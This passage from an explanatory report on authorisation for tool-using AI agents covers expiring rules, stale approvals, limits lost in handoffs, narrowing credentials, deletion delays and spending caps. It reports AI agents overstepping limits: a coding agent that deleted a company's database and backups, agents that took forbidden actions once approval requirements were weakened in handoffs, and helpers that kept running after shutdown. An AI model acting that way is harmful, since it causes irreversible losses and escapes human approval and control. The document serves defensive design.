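A rule can also come to permit more when a tool changes. Suppose the email tool sends only text, and the shop allows all emails to its courier. If a developer later adds attachments, the same rule permits the agent to send the courier a customer list. Zhou and Zhang give a similar case, in which a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

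The remedy is to make rules expire after a set time or when something they depend on changes. The courier rule could end after 30 days or as soon as the shop updates the email tool. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the agent and asks whether an old permission should still apply after the agent's model, memory, helpers or stage of work changes. Renewing every rule after every small update would bring back the prompts that standing rules are meant to avoid, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users already had broad rules by June 2026. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would therefore keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work and have software validate and revoke them automatically.

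### Approvals that go stale

Approval of a single call can also become outdated if the facts behind it change before the call runs. The runtime checks the policy a second time just before it sends a refund, which catches some of these changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends fresh authorisation for every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff.

The runtime should recheck both the policy and the facts the approver relied on. For the choir's jackets, it could store with the finance manager's approval that the warehouse has the jackets and that nobody has refunded the order. If either fact has changed by the time the refund is due, the runtime should ask for approval again.

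Rechecking the budget before making an approved payment prevents overspending, but the payment can still fail after a person has approved it. Peng tested a transfer that waited for a person's approval while other transfers drew on the same budget. When the software only rechecked the budget at the end, the approved transfer failed because a competing transfer had already used the money. When the software reserved the money at the time of the request, the approved transfer went through and the competing one failed. The 16 transfers from other budgets went through in both cases.

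At the shop, a pending $1,200 refund could therefore reserve $1,200 of the day's budget. The reservation needs an expiry time, or forgotten requests would tie up the budget indefinitely. The reservation covers only the money, so the runtime still has to recheck the warehouse record.

### Limits lost between agents

The shop's agent might pass part of a job to a helper, such as an agent that handles only returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how the user's limits can be lost when this happens. The first agent summarises the task, the helper receives only part of the summary, and the helper's credential identifies the software but not the user. The service that receives the call can confirm that the credential is valid, but not that the user agreed to the action.

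*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such limits weaken. In each of its 1,296 simulated cases, a model had correctly noticed that an action still lacked a required approval. The finding then went to a second agent, either unchanged or as a summary, plan or note. In one example, a document needed a security review before the company could share it. The note described the review as a formality to complete later, and the second agent asked to send the document.

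Every requirement kept its force when the finding reached the second agent unchanged. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of requirements had lost their force, and the second agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of those cases. When notes left the approval for someone else to handle, fewer requirements lost their force (76.7%), but the second agent chose forbidden actions more often (60.8%).

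Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, through two versions of the second agent. The agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full requirement cut that rate to zero. The restored text included an instruction to stop, the missing approval, the person who could give it and a safe alternative. Adding an instruction to check for authorisation, without repairing the record, cut the rate to 1.6%, but another agent that relied on the damaged record could make the same mistake.

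These rates are high partly because several of the handoffs deliberately put pressure on the requirement, and the second agent was instructed to proceed despite a mere caveat. The rates don't predict how often ordinary handoffs fail, but they are a good reason to keep limits out of summaries.

A safer design passes the limits as data that the runtime enforces, and lets each agent narrow them but never widen them:

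```
support agent:   read and refund order 1182, up to $140, until 18:00
returns helper:  read and refund order 1182, up to $60, until 15:00
its own helper:  read order 1182, until 14:10
```

In Tallam's design, an agent can do only what every unexpired grant above it in the chain also permits. If the returns helper tried to give its own helper a $500 limit, the $60 limit would still apply. Tallam traces the idea to macaroons, a type of credential. A holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them.

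*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this kind of delegation can't increase an agent's authority. The credential has to contain the actual limits, such as the order and the amount, and the software that checks it has to be able to interpret them.

Narrowing each helper's permissions doesn't limit what several helpers do together, so their actions still need to count toward a shared total. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, does this for computing resources by counting each agent's use against that agent and every agent above it in the chain. The shop could count refunds the same way. It also needs a stop command that reaches every helper, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that helpers can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them.

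### Limiting the damage

Some wrong actions will get through all these checks, so the shop also needs ways to recover. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder said the deletion also removed backups and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Nobody had approved the deletion, but it would have done the same damage if someone had.

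The database was on Railway, a cloud provider that already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them in its dashboard. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent used an API that deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway has since announced the same 48-hour delay for the API, and Abdelwahab adds that backups now have a delay too.

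A delay before deletion becomes permanent works only if it covers every way the agent can delete the data and the agent can't shorten it. It also has to last longer than people take to notice a problem. If the agent deleted the shop's customer records at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay would run out before anyone came back on Monday. But when a customer has asked the shop to erase their data, a longer delay leaves more time in which a leak could expose it.

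Backups help when the delay has run out or the agent has overwritten data instead of deleting it. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents, 40% of the harms with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable. Many programmers rely on version control to undo changes, but it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete. The shop's backups should be kept in a separate account whose credentials the agent never holds, and someone should practise restoring them.

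A spending cap limits losses that the shop can't reverse. Unlike the totals that send refunds to finance, a cap stops the payment whoever has approved it. If the payment provider refuses to pay out more than $6,000 in refunds a day, the most the shop can lose before it notices is

$6,000 × days until someone checks the accounts

With weekly checks, improper refunds within the cap could total $42,000 before anyone notices. Daily checks reduce that to $6,000 without blocking any more refunds. A legitimate refund above the cap would require someone to raise the cap first, using a credential that the agent doesn't have.

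Reversible drafts leave time to catch a mistake before it affects anyone outside the shop. Railway lets customers collect changes to a project, review them together and discard any of them before they take effect. The shop could similarly hold approved emails in an outbox for ten minutes. A support worker who notices a wrong address just after clicking "approve" could then cancel the email, whereas once it has gone out the shop can only send a correction.
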